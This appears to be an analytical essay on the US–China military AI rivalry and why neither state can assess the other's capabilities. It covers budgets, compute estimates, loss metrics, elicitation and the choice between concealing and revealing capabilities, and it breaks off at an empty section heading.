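# The US–China AI arms race: why neither state can assess the other's capabilities

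## The two rivals and what they are building

The United States and China are building artificial intelligence into their weapons, their intelligence services and the systems commanders use to give orders. This includes software that sorts satellite images or drafts plans, tools for breaking into computer networks, and drones that pick their own targets. Russia has used the war in Ukraine to add autonomous targeting to its Lancet attack drones, and Ukraine, Israel, India, Iran and several European states are also investing in military AI. But none of them has both armed forces on the American or Chinese scale and companies that make frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time), so the contest is mainly between the United States and China.

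An American officer planning for a war over Taiwan would want to know whether Chinese drones can still coordinate an attack after jamming cuts their radio links, how fast Chinese software turns a satellite image into a target, and whether Chinese commanders would act on that software's advice. Chinese planners have the same questions about American forces, and lately they also need to know how far American models could get into China's protected networks. Neither side can answer these questions with much confidence. The information gap is the difference between what a state can know about a rival's AI capabilities and what it would need to know to plan with confidence.

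Paul Scharre told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez in October 2025 that a government can count a rival's ships and tanks, but short of fighting, it has no good way to tell whose software for steering a drone swarm is better. Scharre is a former US Army Ranger who led the Pentagon team behind the first American policy on autonomous weapons. American, Chinese and Russian operatives watch one another's factory lines, parades and arms deals for clues, according to The New York Times' *The Escalating Global A.I. Arms Race*, published in April 2026, and it remains unclear which country is furthest ahead.

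### Models, systems and forces

Capability is hard to assess partly because people use the word for three different things. The first is the best models a country has. The second is the military systems built on those models, such as a targeting platform or a drone that navigates by itself. The third is forces trained to operate those systems, with the data, habits and authority to use them effectively.

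The American targeting system Maven illustrates all three. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office describes it as a platform that fuses sensor data to detect objects in real time. The data company Palantir runs the system, which contained a military version of Anthropic's model Claude when American and Israeli forces struck Iran in February 2026. The New York Times reported that the software ranked targets, suggested weapons, worked out fuel and ammunition, and helped generate thousands of targets in the opening weeks. But Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) told the newspaper that the claims for Maven might be overstated, and that much of the American advantage came from the amount of data flowing in and the skill of the people using it. A rival that copied the software could still lack that data and skill.

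The layers also change at very different speeds. Most outside estimates put China's models some months behind, but armed forces take years to absorb new AI, which is why The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, called the American lead in models "effectively meaningless" from a military standpoint. In his interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Scharre said that the US military is "charitably" five years behind the frontier in adopting AI, and maybe more like ten, so a lead of six to twelve months among the laboratories makes no difference.

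Part of that judgement is out of date. *U.S. military wants AI dominance. Feuds and China may thwart it* (2026) cites an unnamed official who said that, by the summer of 2026, the Pentagon had put a version of Google's Gemini model into use within four days of its commercial release. But the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* still criticised the "slow and incomplete application" of battlefield lessons to American training and doctrine. Changing how forces train and fight is harder than delivering a model, and faster delivery does not solve that problem.

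### The American programme

On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed an AI Acceleration Strategy for the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. The memorandum contains orders with deadlines, though its rhetoric may deserve some skepticism because it was the third such strategy in four years, by the count in Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026). It requires that the newest commercial models reach military users within 30 days of public release (Department of War, 2026). It also gives officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts, so that suppliers cannot forbid uses that the law permits. A new board meets monthly and may waive internal rules, but not statutes, that slow a project. Hegseth writes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect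 alignment", where alignment is the degree to which an AI system does what people intend.

The strategy relies on seven "pace-setting projects". Swarm Forge pairs elite units with technology companies to test ways of fighting with AI and against it. Agent Network develops AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, for work ranging from campaign planning to strikes. Ender's Foundry builds simulations. Open Arsenal is meant to turn technical intelligence about an enemy into new weapons "in hours not years". Project Grant concerns deterrence. The last two projects are for office work as well as combat. GenAI.mil gives commercial models to the department's three million military and civilian staff, and Enterprise Agents automates their paperwork.

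The Pentagon rents nearly all of the underlying models rather than making them. According to The Cipher Brief, Anthropic was the first company to put frontier models on classified government networks, with a $200 million contract in July 2025. Talks then broke down because the company would not drop its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label it had previously kept for foreign adversaries, and Anthropic sued. In mid-July 2026 the Air Force told major contractors to remove the company's products from weapons and control software by 1 September. Within a month it told them they could ignore the instruction for now.

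Meanwhile the National Security Agency, which handles signals intelligence and codes, kept using Anthropic's Mythos model to find security flaws in the Pentagon's own systems and to test how well the model could break into heavily protected foreign ones. According to *U.S. military wants AI dominance. Feuds and China may thwart it*, one recently departed official called giving up Mythos "unilateral disarmament". A Chinese analyst trying to work out which models the US military could count on in a war would have had to revise the answer several times in a year, and American officials might have had the same difficulty.

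New organisations have followed the new tools, at least on paper. On 19 September 2026 President Trump said that he would form an "AI Force" on the model of the Space Force and appoint an AI czar, as related in ABC News' *Trump says he will form new 'AI Force'* (2026). He offered few details about its mission, its authority or its place in government, Graham (2026), in *Trump wants an ‘AI Force.’ What would that actually look like?*, observed, and in late September it was still a proposal. (The administration has also begun to write "super intelligence" where it used to write "artificial intelligence". The change is one of vocabulary, and some experts told Terrill (2026), in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*, that the new term is more aspirational than accurate.)

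The Autonomous Warfare Command is further along. Hegseth announced it on 30 September, with a target date of 1 October 2027. It is meant to buy drones and robots and bring them into use across the services. Hegseth is also creating new military job specialties so that people can make a career in autonomous warfare, Vincent (2026) reported in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*. This is the part of the American programme aimed most directly at training forces rather than buying models or machines. But the command's start-up money depends on a bill whose passage was already in doubt in October, according to Myers (2026) in *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command*.

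### The Chinese programme

China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), describe their modernization in three overlapping phases. Mechanization means acquiring modern vehicles, ships and aircraft. Informatization means linking them through information technology, for better command and more precise strikes. Intelligentization, the phase now under way, means applying AI and related technologies to all of these systems. In a 2017 speech, President Xi Jinping called for the PLA to speed up intelligentization, and the country's fourteenth five-year plan repeated the call. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick 2024), a CSET study, is probably the best account of the doctrine in English. Its most useful finding for a foreign planner is that the PLA has published no official guidance on how it would fight an "intelligentized" war and keeps the definition vague on purpose.

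Intelligentization appeals to Chinese strategists because they see it as a chance to catch up with the United States or pass it. Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, formerly of the Central Military Commission, which commands the PLA, has called it a "rare opportunity" to overtake competitors, as a driver might on a bend.

According to Bresnick, the PLA is buying or developing software for intelligence analysis, target recognition, logistics and information warfare. He also lists communications that resist jamming, neural networks to guide missiles and hypersonic glide vehicles, and uncrewed vehicles for use in the air, on the ground, on the sea surface and underwater. At the 2024 air show in Zhuhai, the state arms maker Norinco presented a brigade of armoured vehicles and drones under AI control, and another state company showed a 16-ton jet drone that could release dozens of smaller ones in flight.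 Such displays are weak evidence that a system works, and weaker evidence that a unit can use it. Procurement records are slightly better evidence. Probasco reviewed thousands of PLA purchasing documents and found projects that mirror American ones, including an attempt to reproduce the Joint Fires Network, which lets a sensor in one part of the world direct a weapon in another.

Under a policy called military-civil fusion, the Chinese state draws private companies into military procurement and joint research with the PLA. Because the technology has both civilian and military uses, outsiders struggle to tell civilian work from military work. In February 2026 the Pentagon added Alibaba and Baidu, two of China's largest technology firms, to its list of Chinese military companies. DeepSeek, which makes AI models, has a part in modernizing the PLA's health care, according to an analysis cited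 by The Cipher Brief. Both militaries rely on commercial AI, but Beijing can direct its companies in a way Washington has so far failed to do with Anthropic, though the Chinese companies may not comply with much enthusiasm or skill.

Chinese experts are less confident than the air shows suggest. Bresnick read 130 Chinese-language journal articles from 2020 to 2022 and closely studied the 59 that discussed obstacles. Many of the writers thought the PLA was behind the US military. They worried about collecting and managing military data, about high-end sensors, and about weak standards and testing. They also doubted that communications would keep working in a hard-fought war, or that AI systems could be trusted not to hit friendly troops or widen a conflict.

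These articles were written for Chinese specialists, so they are unlikely to be deliberate attempts to deceive foreigners. But their authors may not have known about the most secret programmes, censorship may have removed the frankest papers, and the whole sample predates the frontier models that both militaries now want. The complaints about data and testing probably still hold, because better models do not fix those problems. Scharre heard a similar wariness about AI from serving and former Chinese officers, along with a strong wish to keep control at the top. He worries that a military that believes it is behind might field unreliable systems anyway.

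Spending is the hardest thing for outsiders to assess. Some researchers told The New York Times that China's spending on military AI is comparable to that of the United States. But Beijing classifies these budgets, so "comparable" could mean a wide range of amounts.

### An arms race, or a contest in adoption?

Hegseth's strategy and his department's budget both use the phrase "the AI arms race". Scharre has objected to the phrase since a 2021 essay for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS). He says scholars reserve "arms race" for cases where competition between two countries drives their military spending above normal levels, as with battleships before the First World War. By that test, he sees no arms race in AI. He told 80,000 Hours that a Bloomberg count from a couple of years earlier had put AI at about 1% of the US defence budget, which in his view is "not even a priority".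 He sees a competition over adoption instead. He expects both countries to have roughly the same technology, and the advantage to go to whichever military works out how to use it.

The 1% figure may be out of date, because the Pentagon has since asked for much more. The numbers below come from the Department of War's *FY2027 Budget Request Overview Book* (2026), which covers the fiscal year that began on 1 October 2026. The "one-off bill" is extra money that the administration hoped to secure through reconciliation, a procedure that needs only a simple majority in the Senate.

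| Request for fiscal 2027, $ billion | Regular budget | One-off bill | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI and command networks | 12.5 | 46.0 | 58.5 |
| Autonomous and remotely operated systems | 14.8 | 39.2 | 54.0 |
| Whole department | 1,100 | 350 | 1,450 |
| AI and command networks as a share of the whole | 1.1% | 13.1% | 4.0% |

AI takes about 4% of the full budget request, four times Scharre's figure. Nearly all of the increase is a single item, a $46 billion "AI Arsenal" of government-owned supercomputers. Without the one-off bill, the share drops to 1.1%, almost exactly Scharre's figure. On 23 November Senator Chris Coons, the senior Democrat on the Senate's defence spending subcommittee, said that Congress was "out of time" to pass that bill, as reported by Beinart (2026) in *Coons*. Senators have moved nearly $69 billion of the one-off requests into their regular bill, the Senate Appropriations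 Committee's *Defense, 2027*, so some of the AI money could still be approved. The AI share for 2027 still looks likely to end up nearer 1% than 4%.

This supports Scharre's figure more than his argument, because his definition concerns growth and rivalry, and a share of the budget measures neither. Spending on drones is a better test, and by that measure the request looks much more like a race. The Pentagon had sought $13.4 billion for autonomous systems the year before, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons* (2026), so $54 billion would be a fourfold rise. That rise also depends largely on the one-off bill. Funding for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, an office that tests and buys drones, would go from $225.9 million to $54.6 billion, but Breaking Defense (2026) found only $1 billion of that in the regular budget.

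In September 2025 China paraded drones built to fly into battle beside fighter jets. Pentagon officials concluded that their own programme was behind and pressed American companies to hurry, and the defence start-up Anduril began making a similar aircraft three months ahead of schedule. This is an example of a security dilemma, in which steps that one state takes for its own defence make another feel less safe, and the other responds in kind.

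The 1% figure is also weak because defence budgets leave out most of the money behind military AI. Private investors fund the frontier models, and Hegseth's strategy relies on the "hundreds of billions" they are putting in. A military that rents its models can gain a lot of capability for very little money, though it can also lose it quickly, as the Anthropic affair suggests. According to Scharre, the Pentagon itself has no good internal figure for its AI spending because the money is scattered over so many programmes. Chinese intelligence is therefore unlikely to be able to work out the total.

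Others compare the AI arms race to the beginning of the nuclear age. CIA director John Ratcliffe has said it would "not be misplaced" to call AI's capabilities "akin to digital nuclear weapons". Anduril founder Palmer Luckey told The New York Times that the United States, China and Russia are building AI arms for deterrence and "mutually assured destruction". *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race* (Ferguson, 2026) claims more broadly that AI is reordering what determines military power.

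The nuclear comparison fits the technology badly, though it captures the stakes some officials see. Only governments held nuclear weapons, and the basic methods of building them have changed little in 80 years, whereas private companies build AI, sell it widely and update it constantly. In his version of the comparison, Luckey argues that neither side would risk a war if both knew what the machines could do, but neither knows. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, rejects the arms-race frame altogether. He told the same paper that AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity, and that nobody speaks of an electricity arms race.

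Much of this dispute goes away when the three layers are considered separately. The race in models is mostly between companies and uses mostly private money. In drones and other systems, something close to a classic arms race may be starting, if Congress pays for it. Scharre's idea of an adoption competition describes trained forces well, and he doubts that anyone can say who is ahead. Scharre (2026) blames slow purchasing, bureaucracy and a military culture that resists change for holding the Americans back, and $46 billion of supercomputers would not fix those problems.

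Jack Shanahan, the retired general who helped create Maven, is less concerned with the label than with the risk that both countries will field untested systems "because we each feel like the other side is hiding something from us".

### Disclosure, reassurance and checking

AI was on the agenda when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. Governments have several ways to ease the kind of suspicion Shanahan describes, but public debate tends to treat them as the same.

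A transparency measure is any step by which a state discloses information about its capabilities, whether or not anyone checks that information. The Pentagon's budget book is a transparency measure by this definition, and so, in a sense, was the parade in Beijing. Other states can learn something useful from an unchecked disclosure, but they have to take it on trust.

A confidence-building measure is a voluntary step, such as a hotline or advance notice of an exercise, meant to reduce misunderstanding without limiting weapons.

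Verification means checking, without relying on trust, whether a state is keeping an agreement. For example, European law limits how long a lorry driver may spend at the wheel, and a sealed recorder in the cab logs the hours so that an inspector can check them without relying on the driver's word.

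## Why military AI is hard to observe from outside

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union froze their numbers of long-range missile launchers without letting inspectors in, because each could count the other's silos from space. Diplomats call the satellites, radars and listening posts that a state uses to watch another from outside "national technical means". These tools work much less well against AI, even when nobody is trying to hide anything.

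### Missiles and software

| Can a rival... | Long-range missile | Military AI system |
|---|---|---|
| count it? | Yes: launchers are large and fairly few | No: software has no fixed number of copies |
| see it from above? | Usually | Only the building or vehicle that houses it |
| watch a test? | Yes: radar and infrared sensors pick up a launch | Rarely: most tests happen inside a computer |
| tell it from a civilian version? | Mostly, though space rockets are close relatives | Often not: both may use the same model |
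| expect it to be the same next month? | Yes: the American Minuteman III has served since 1970 | No: a new version can arrive overnight |

The table slightly overstates how easy missiles are to observe. Satellites cannot see how many warheads are under a nose cone, and crews can hide a mobile launcher in a forest. But these errors concern a large object that the observer knows exists, whereas the most important part of an AI system is a file.

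An AI model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, are stored in a file. A trillion weights at one byte each take up a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Copying the file leaves the original in place, so an outside observer sees nothing leave the company or arrive at an army base. The owner may not notice either. Chinese hackers in the operation known as Volt Typhoon had been inside critical American infrastructure for years before they were discovered in 2023. The essay *Don’t Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* uses that case to argue that a state cannot know what its rivals have already taken or what they know about its AI.

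A drone's exterior reveals little about what it can do. Two drones can have the same airframe, camera, radio and onboard computer but different software. A soldier steers the first by video, so it is useless once jamming cuts the link. The second has software that recognises armoured vehicles and can finish the attack alone. Photographs cannot distinguish the two, and a test flight might not either, because both drones fly into the target. An observer could listen for the pilot's radio signals, but a drone that steers itself may still exchange signals with its base. Its owner can also switch the autonomy off for exercises and on for a war.

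Engineers can learn more from a captured drone than by observing one from a distance. They can identify the processor, which limits the software that the drone can run, and they may be able to extract the software itself. Even then, they learn only about the version that the drone was running when it was captured.

Commercial models change just as quickly. Now that the Pentagon can adopt a new version of Gemini within days, a Chinese assessment that took a month to write might describe a model the Americans had already replaced. And because AI is dual-use (it has both civilian and military uses), the military version may differ from the office version only in its further training, its permissions and the data it can reach, none of which satellites can detect.

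### Estimating a training run from a power supply

Analysts usually cannot examine a model's weights, so they often estimate the effort that went into producing them. The usual measure is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model.

Suppose that satellite photographs of substations and cooling equipment suggest that a Chinese data centre delivers 100 megawatts to its computers. At about 1.4 kilowatts per chip, that is enough for some 70,000 chips. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a training run of 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, comes to:

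70,000 × (4 × 10¹⁴) × (7.8 × 10⁶) ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁶ operations

The analyst has guessed most of these inputs. Half the halls may be empty, or the chips may draw more or less power than assumed. Utilisation, the share of a chip's top speed that it achieves in practice, depends on the engineers' skill. Photographs don't show when a run began or ended. The next table allows for an error of a factor of two in either direction in each of the number of chips, the utilisation and the length of the run. The last row also allows for the laboratory's algorithms being a year ahead of or behind what the analyst assumes, at a rate of progress explained below.

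| Sources of error, added one at a time | Low estimate | High estimate | High ÷ low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | 4.4 × 10²⁶ | 4 |
| Utilisation | 5.6 × 10²⁵ | 8.9 × 10²⁶ | 16 |
| Length of the run | 2.8 × 10²⁵ | 1.8 × 10²⁷ | 64 |
| Algorithms (effective compute) | 4.6 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 × 10²⁸ | about 2,300 |

The 64-fold range is a worst case, since all three errors would have to be in the same direction. If the errors are independent and each is typically a factor of two, the combined error is about a factor of 3.3 either way. The estimate then ranges from about 7 × 10²⁵ to 7 × 10²⁶, or roughly elevenfold.

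How much does an elevenfold error matter? Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, offer a way to convert it into capability. They combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 standard tests, into a single scale, and fitted this relation:

C = k ln F + b

Here C is a model's capability, F is its training compute and b is the quality of its algorithms. The constant k, about 0.17, sets how much capability rises with compute. On this scale the best models were improving by about 0.55 points a year. An elevenfold error in compute shifts the capability estimate by 0.4 points, or about nine months of progress, and a 64-fold error shifts it by 0.7 points, or about fifteen months. The method's error can therefore easily exceed what the analyst is trying to measure, which is a gap of some months between American and Chinese models.

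Uncertainty about algorithms makes a laboratory's capabilities much harder to estimate. Ho and colleagues found that better algorithms raised frontier capability by about 0.3 points a year for a fixed amount of compute, so the compute needed to reach a given capability fell about sixfold each year. A laboratory whose methods are a year ahead of what an analyst assumes therefore gets six times as much effective compute from the same chips. If the analyst could be wrong by a year in either direction, the total uncertainty grows to about 1.3 points, which is more than the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

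A margin of one year either way may be too wide for a laboratory that publishes its methods and too narrow for a secret one. The sixfold figure is also uncertain because it depends on k, which the researchers could estimate from only three families of Meta's Llama models. Estimates of yearly progress were fourfold using Llama 2 and twentyfold using Llama 3.1, and the full range ran from no progress to fiftyfold.

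Some laboratories seem to train models far more efficiently than average. The AI company Magic reported in September 2026 that it had matched the base version of DeepSeek's V4 Pro, a leading Chinese open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download), with about a fiftieth of the operations. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) puts the cost at about half a million dollars and the compute at half of GPT-3's roughly 3 × 10²³ operations. The imaginary data centre above could do that job in about an hour and a half, and an analyst watching its power lines would have no reason to notice.

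Outsiders have already made this kind of mistake about American companies. On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that people generally overestimated the compute behind its Claude models. Most of those released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. The imaginary data centre could do that much in about 40 days. The figure covers only most of the models, so the largest may still have used more, as the commenter Vladimir Nesov pointed out in a reply collected in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). The people who guessed too high could use these models every day and read the company's technical reports, but someone estimating the compute behind a classified Chinese model could do neither.

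### Perplexity and the search for a better number

Compute measures what goes into a model, so an analyst might prefer to measure its output. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed one such measure, perplexity, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* on 22 November 2026. He argued that AI developers should use it to compare their models, and published OpenAI's own figures, although he knew they would show competitors where the company stood.

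In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next fragment of a text. Perplexity measures how uncertain its predictions are. A perplexity of 2 means the model does about as well, on average, as if it were choosing between two equally likely continuations. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, and a lower loss is better. Pachocki suggested that developers agree on limits and not cross each one until they had become better at understanding and monitoring their models.

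Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December by publishing the company's loss figures and arguing that loss is a poor basis for a limit. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool, but it takes no account of reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for its successes. Figures for four OpenAI models show how much this leaves out. They come from 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a detailed Chinese account of the exchange, and the capability scores come from Anthropic's in-house version of an index based on the method of Ho and colleagues.

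| OpenAI model | Loss (lower is better) | Capability score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit based on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, even though o3 was more capable. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) similarly points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have nearly the same loss, although almost three years separate them.

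Losses reported by different companies are also not directly comparable. Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra have similar capability scores, 179.4 and 176.4, even though their losses of 0.237 and 0.761 would suggest a large lead for Anthropic. OpenAI measures loss on its own code, and the two companies split text into fragments differently. Davidmanheim (2026) explained in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic uses many more fragments per word, which makes each one easier to predict.

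Kaplan's objection about incentives matters most for rival states. A developer could make a model's loss look worse at almost no cost, because customers do not pay for low loss. But to make the model look worse on a broad test of ability, the developer would have to sell a worse product or lie. Kaplan also fears that a cap on pretraining would push companies towards heavier reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more dangerous.

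Even accurate data can have more than one plausible explanation. Cotra and Denain (2026) report in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that OpenAI's loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the preceding years. This could mean that AI research itself has sped up. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) offers a more mundane explanation, that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and the delayed improvements then arrived together. A foreign intelligence service with the same graph would have to decide whether its rival was accelerating or had caught up after a delay.

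A broad index avoids some of these problems but has its own limits. Ho and colleagues say that no single number can describe a model. Claude models did better than their overall score predicted on a coding test and worse on one that involved images, while some Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. A planner worried about attacks on computer networks would therefore need a different ranking from one worried about targeting from satellite photographs. Their method is also slow to detect changes in the speed of progress. In simulations it took two or three months to detect a doubling, and when nothing had changed it raised a false alarm 38% of the time on average.

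Kaplan proposes combining several measures and relying on outside evaluators who work inside the companies. That seems sensible for an industry, but it depends on access that neither Washington nor Beijing is likely to give the other.

### What developers do not know about their own models

A spy inside a leading AI company would learn a great deal but might still be unable to answer a military planner's most important questions, because the company's own researchers are often unsure what their models can do.

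One reason is that weak elicitation makes a model look less capable than it is. Elicitation means bringing out what a model can do through prompting, tools and further training. The same model may fail a task when given one short prompt but succeed when it can run code, search documents and try again. According to *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI paper based on interviews with American national security experts, models that reason at length before answering have made capabilities harder to judge. Many tasks that a model cannot do at low effort become possible when it has enough computing power to think them through. A failed test therefore shows only that the model failed with the tools and computing budget it was given.

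Unequal access affects even comparisons between American companies. 机器之心 noted that when Anthropic compared its models with OpenAI's, it tested Claude in its best in-house configuration and OpenAI's models in their publicly available form. The three-point gap between Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra may partly reflect these different test conditions.

Developers also have trouble predicting what their next model will be able to do, even when they can forecast its loss quite well. Pachocki expects new abilities to appear as the loss of OpenAI's models falls a little further, but wrote, in a passage that Davidmanheim quotes, "I don't know what those capabilities will be." Pachocki added that OpenAI might not be testing for them yet.

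Between August and October 2026, a small METR team spent 11 weeks studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the closest thing to a friendly inspection of a frontier laboratory. The team saw internal performance data on released and unreleased models, looked at compute and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. Its main estimate was that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace, but the figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the team analysed the tests (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

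METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both METR's and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to put it together. Lorica notes that METR's team did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or its unreleased models. Readers of the published version know less than the team did, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team had found most informative. If an invited team could not determine in 11 weeks how much AI R&D had accelerated at one company, an intelligence service working from fragments of evidence is unlikely to do better.

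Outsiders also never get to test internal models. Anthropic's December figures included three, from August, September and November. The September model scored 181.8, already better than the 179.4 of Fable 5.2, the best public Claude, and the November model scored 186.3. A Chinese team that carefully tested Fable 5.2 would still have underestimated Anthropic by 6.9 points, more than the 4.7 points Anthropic gained between Fable 5 in June and Fable 5.1 in August.

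Carlos Perez of the security firm TrustedSec told The Cipher Brief that China operates models it does not make public, so the real gap between the US and China may be smaller or larger than public comparisons suggest.

### From a good model to a good force

An analyst who knew exactly how good a rival's best model was still would not know how the rival would fight, because that depends on how well its forces have absorbed the technology. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, told Pruet and colleagues that a military unable to absorb AI is like a person at a feast with their jaw wired shut.

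The accuracy of target-recognition software depends on the enemy's decoys, camouflage and jamming, and on whether its training data included anything like them, whereas a missile has much the same range against any enemy. Engineers can measure the software's accuracy on last year's images, but it could drop sharply on the first day of a war. They might not know whether their own system has this weakness, and it is even harder for them to know whether a rival's does.

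According to The Cipher Brief, frontier models are a poor basis for judging weapons. OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon provides its models only through the cloud, so the armed forces cannot build them into weapons or sensors. A drone that has lost its radio link must rely on software that fits on its own processor, and a GPT model's score on a mathematics test indicates almost nothing about how well that software works. In March 2026 the US Army announced ARIA, a project to develop AI that keeps working when communications fail, but it was still at an early stage.

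Aaron Estes, a former defence and intelligence official, told the same publication that speed of deployment, operational data, links to command systems and willingness to use AI in real work also matter. A foreign analyst might learn something about deployment from contracts and exercises. Willingness is harder to judge because it depends on what a commander would do under pressure with a recommendation that may be wrong.

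*Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* lists military technologies that performed in ways their users had not expected: tanks and machine guns in the First World War, radar and strategic bombing in the Second, and small drones in recent wars. All of these involved physical objects, and in most cases both sides could examine something similar beforehand.

### Chips, power stations and factories

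One objection to this pessimistic account is that AI still needs a great deal of equipment. Models run on chips that only a few factories can make. Satellites can photograph the substations and cooling plant that data centres need, and drones leave factories in crates. Even a stolen model is of little use without computers to run it.

This is a good reply, and it rules out some of the more alarming possibilities. A country with few chips could not run millions of AI agents at once, however clever its algorithms. Chips also limit how many experiments a laboratory can carry out. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan, who thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without any single run above 10²⁶ operations, still calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research. A count of a country's chips is therefore a reasonable guide to how much AI it could use and how fast it might progress over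 several years, even if it cannot identify the best model today. (Policing a treaty would need a much closer count than satellites can provide.)

Pruet and colleagues suggest measuring how fast a country can produce useful output from its models and how long its government would need to redirect the country's computers to a national emergency. Both seem more useful to a military planner than a guess at the size of one training run. The second depends on law and organisation as much as on hardware, and Beijing may be able to redirect private data centres faster than Washington can.

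A data centre draws power whether it is training a model, running experiments or answering customers' questions, so seeing one does not show how its owners are using it. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish how they divide their compute among such uses, because outsiders cannot see this. The absence of a huge data centre also proves less than it once did. Pruet and colleagues warn that advances inside a small data centre may be "essentially impossible" for an adversary to see.

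If analysts can photograph a drone plant and track deliveries of motors and batteries to it, they can probably estimate how many drones it makes each month. The estimate is useful because ten thousand simple drones are dangerous even if a pilot has to steer each one. However, it does not show how many of the drones could find a target after losing the pilot's signal.

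## Why governments and companies hide or exaggerate what they have

A government with a new military capability has to choose between showing it and hiding it. The capability can deter rivals only if they know about it, but if they know, they may build a defence. In the film *Dr. Strangelove*, the Soviet Union has a machine that will destroy the world if anyone attacks, but American leaders learn of it only when their bombers are already on the way. The political scientists Green and Long opened *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (2017) with this film and later developed a theory of the problem.

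Green and Long argue in *Conceal or Reveal?*, an article in *International Security*, that a state in a long peacetime rivalry may gain more from revealing a secret capability to impress its rivals than from saving it for a surprise in a war that never comes. Scholars had mostly assumed that states gain little by revealing capabilities that rely on secrecy. Green and Long expect a state to reveal a capability when it could replace what it loses and when the rival might not manage an effective countermeasure. They expect it to conceal a capability that it couldn't replace and that the rival could quickly counter. They found that the theory fitted American efforts to track Soviet missile submarines during the Cold War, though that is only one country's behaviour in one contest.

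The choice is also less stark than their title suggests. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, points out that a navy can advertise its ability to hit ships from hundreds of miles away while keeping the missile's technical details secret. Holmes, who teaches at the US Naval War College, adds that secrecy has a military drawback, because a weapon may fail when needed if crews never practise with it in realistic conditions.

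### An exploit, a swarm and a targeting system

A cyber exploit breaks into a computer through a flaw, ideally one that the computer's owner does not know about. It loses more from exposure than almost any other weapon, because once the owner knows which flaw it uses, a patch can make it useless within days on the machines that install the patch. A state can hardly demonstrate an exploit to a rival without giving it away.

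A drone swarm keeps more of its value after it has been shown. A rival that watches a hundred drones attack together learns that it needs jammers, guns or interceptors, but buying them and training crews takes years. It still makes sense to hide the software when showing the swarm in flight, because an enemy who understood the radio links and the rules for sharing out targets might confuse the whole group cheaply.

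A targeting system such as Maven probably loses the least from being revealed. Much of its advantage comes from data and practised staff, which a rival cannot remove by patching its software. The enemy can disperse its forces and put out decoys, but armies do that against any good surveillance. Knowing exactly what the software looks for would be more useful, since the enemy could then design decoys to fool it. American behaviour fits this ranking fairly well. The Pentagon describes Maven in public, but its agencies do not publish the flaws they find in foreign networks.

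AI makes it harder to say whether a state should hide its exploits. If a model can find new flaws every week, its owner can replace a lost exploit and so loses less by revealing one. But a rival with a similar model can also find and patch its own flaws faster. A state might instead announce that it has such a model without revealing any particular flaw, which deters rivals while giving up less. Even that helps rivals, because once they know such a model is possible, they know where to focus their effort. In *Correspondence*, a published exchange with Green and Long, Allison, Herzog and colleagues (2020) discuss the related risk that the technology spreads.

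### What each side keeps back

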